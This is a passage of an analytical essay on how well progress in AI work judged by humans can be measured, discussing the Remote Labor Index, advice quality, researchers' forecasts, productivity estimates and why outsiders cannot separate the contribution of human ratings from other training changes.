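The best evidence of progress in human-judged work comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid a professional to do. People judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

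People assess whole pieces of work against a professional standard, so this is much stronger evidence than a preference for one chat answer over another. It shows that progress has extended beyond tasks with a single correct answer. But a model can do well on a test judged by people without having learned the skill from human feedback. A product design, for example, has to open in the right program and have the right dimensions, and an agent can practise both with automatic checks. Human ratings may have improved the design's appearance, but it is impossible to tell from the final score how much each kind of training added.

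The index also cannot measure how far an agent has surpassed a professional, because a slightly better result and a far better one each count as one success.

The evidence is weaker for writing and advice. In June 2022, Smith asked GPT-3 whether studying after a test could improve his score, and it replied that "it couldn't hurt to try". A year later, ChatGPT explained that this was unlikely because the test was already over. Smith called the new answer much better, though too long. The improvement is obvious, but the question is easy, so we can infer little from it about the quality of advice on a divorce or a difficult diagnosis.

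Training may make some writing worse. According to 张, Schulman said that reinforcement learning had narrowed models' creative writing, so that they kept reusing the same themes and character names. He added that many openly available models had been trained on Claude's output and now shared its verbal habits. Ratings of single answers would miss this loss, because a reader may prefer one story to an older model's and notice only after reading many that they are all alike. Schulman's account is an experienced researcher's observation, not a controlled comparison.

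Marcus mentions then-unpublished results that the AI researcher Niloofar Mireshghallah had sent him. Progress looked exponential on a mathematics test, seemed to have slowed on a coding test, and was slower and more linear on a task that involved privacy and understanding what other people know. The difference between the mathematics test and the privacy task is what one would expect if skills judged by humans improved more slowly. However, the apparent slowdown in coding doesn't fit this explanation, since programs are easy to test, and three benchmarks cannot establish a general difference.

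People's impressions of a model also change over time. In Patel's discussion, Schulman described a cycle in which a new model amazes people but "starts to feel dumb after a month or so". People may rate a model too high at first because they haven't yet found its weaknesses, and too low later because they expect more. If both effects are common, models could get better or worse while their approval rate stays steady.

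A better test of advice would have specialists compare answers from models released a year apart, without knowing which model gave which answer. Researchers would also need to track what happened to people who took the advice, since the specialists might all make the same mistake. Even a clear improvement would not show that human feedback had caused it.

### Forecasts that are not due yet

Patel subtitled his discussion "We're nowhere near the ceiling". He also asked the three researchers for the most likely technical reason if superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036. Millidge thought AI might excel at every benchmark and training exercise but still do badly in the real world, though he considered this unlikely. Schulman expected that research might still depend on whatever models did worst, especially judgement and checking their own work. O'Neill wondered how far current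 methods are from the best possible learner. According to 张's report of his answer, progress may require new inventions that today's AI cannot make.

None of them named the limits of human raters as the main barrier when answering that question. This is weak evidence, because Patel had not asked about raters and Schulman's concern about judgement is related to those limits. According to 张, Schulman said elsewhere in the discussion that deciding what people want would be the last job left to humans, and that companies need large teams to judge how models should behave in countless situations. On this view, human feedback could remain necessary for setting goals long after models had stopped learning new skills from it.

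The predicted tenfold rise in productivity would require AI to do 90% of a researcher's work, even if it did that share instantly and the rest took no longer than before. Doing half the work instantly would only double productivity. This is why, as Schulman remarked, a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make its user 100 times more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported its researchers' own estimate of about a fourfold increase, while a METR study reported about a twofold one. Both advised great caution about these figures.

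### Why outsiders cannot divide the credit

Developers usually change several things at once to produce a better model. Suppose a model scores 50 before two changes and 70 after both. Better human ratings alone would have raised the score to 52, and training on more problems with automatically checkable answers alone would have raised it to 55. The ratings therefore add 2 points if they are introduced first and 15 if they are introduced second. Both figures are correct, and they differ because each change makes the other more useful.

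The developer could find this out by training four versions: one with neither change, two with one change each, and one with both. With three changes, it would need eight versions. Few companies can afford to do this with their largest models, and the companies that run such tests have commercial reasons to keep the results private. An outsider usually sees only the increase from 50 to 70.

A company's list of training stages also doesn't establish whether human ratings contributed to a model. Millidge said that much of the recent progress came from mid-training, a stage in which models learn from large amounts of artificial reasoning before the main reinforcement learning. According to 张, Millidge thought this stage could take a model 80% of the way to its final level. If an earlier model trained on human ratings produced that reasoning, the ratings contributed to the new model even though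 no person had judged the new model's output.

The same thing happens between companies. A model trained on Claude's answers inherits some effects of the feedback Anthropic collected. Its developer could truthfully report that it had used no human ratings, even though Anthropic's ratings had shaped the answers the model learned from.

Access to confidential information helps only to a degree. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and even the people who had seen it remained unsure how to combine it.

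Ivanov used published measurements to predict a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its pretraining loss and release date. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best openly available models. This suggests that roughly half of the progress (margin of error 35% to 75%) came from something other than better text prediction.

That half includes training on checkable problems, human ratings, AI feedback, answers copied from stronger models and longer chains of thought. Models released in the same period tended to adopt all of these, so their effects cannot be separated by release date. Ivanov also warns that his estimate may not apply to the leading private models, whose developers publish even less about their training.
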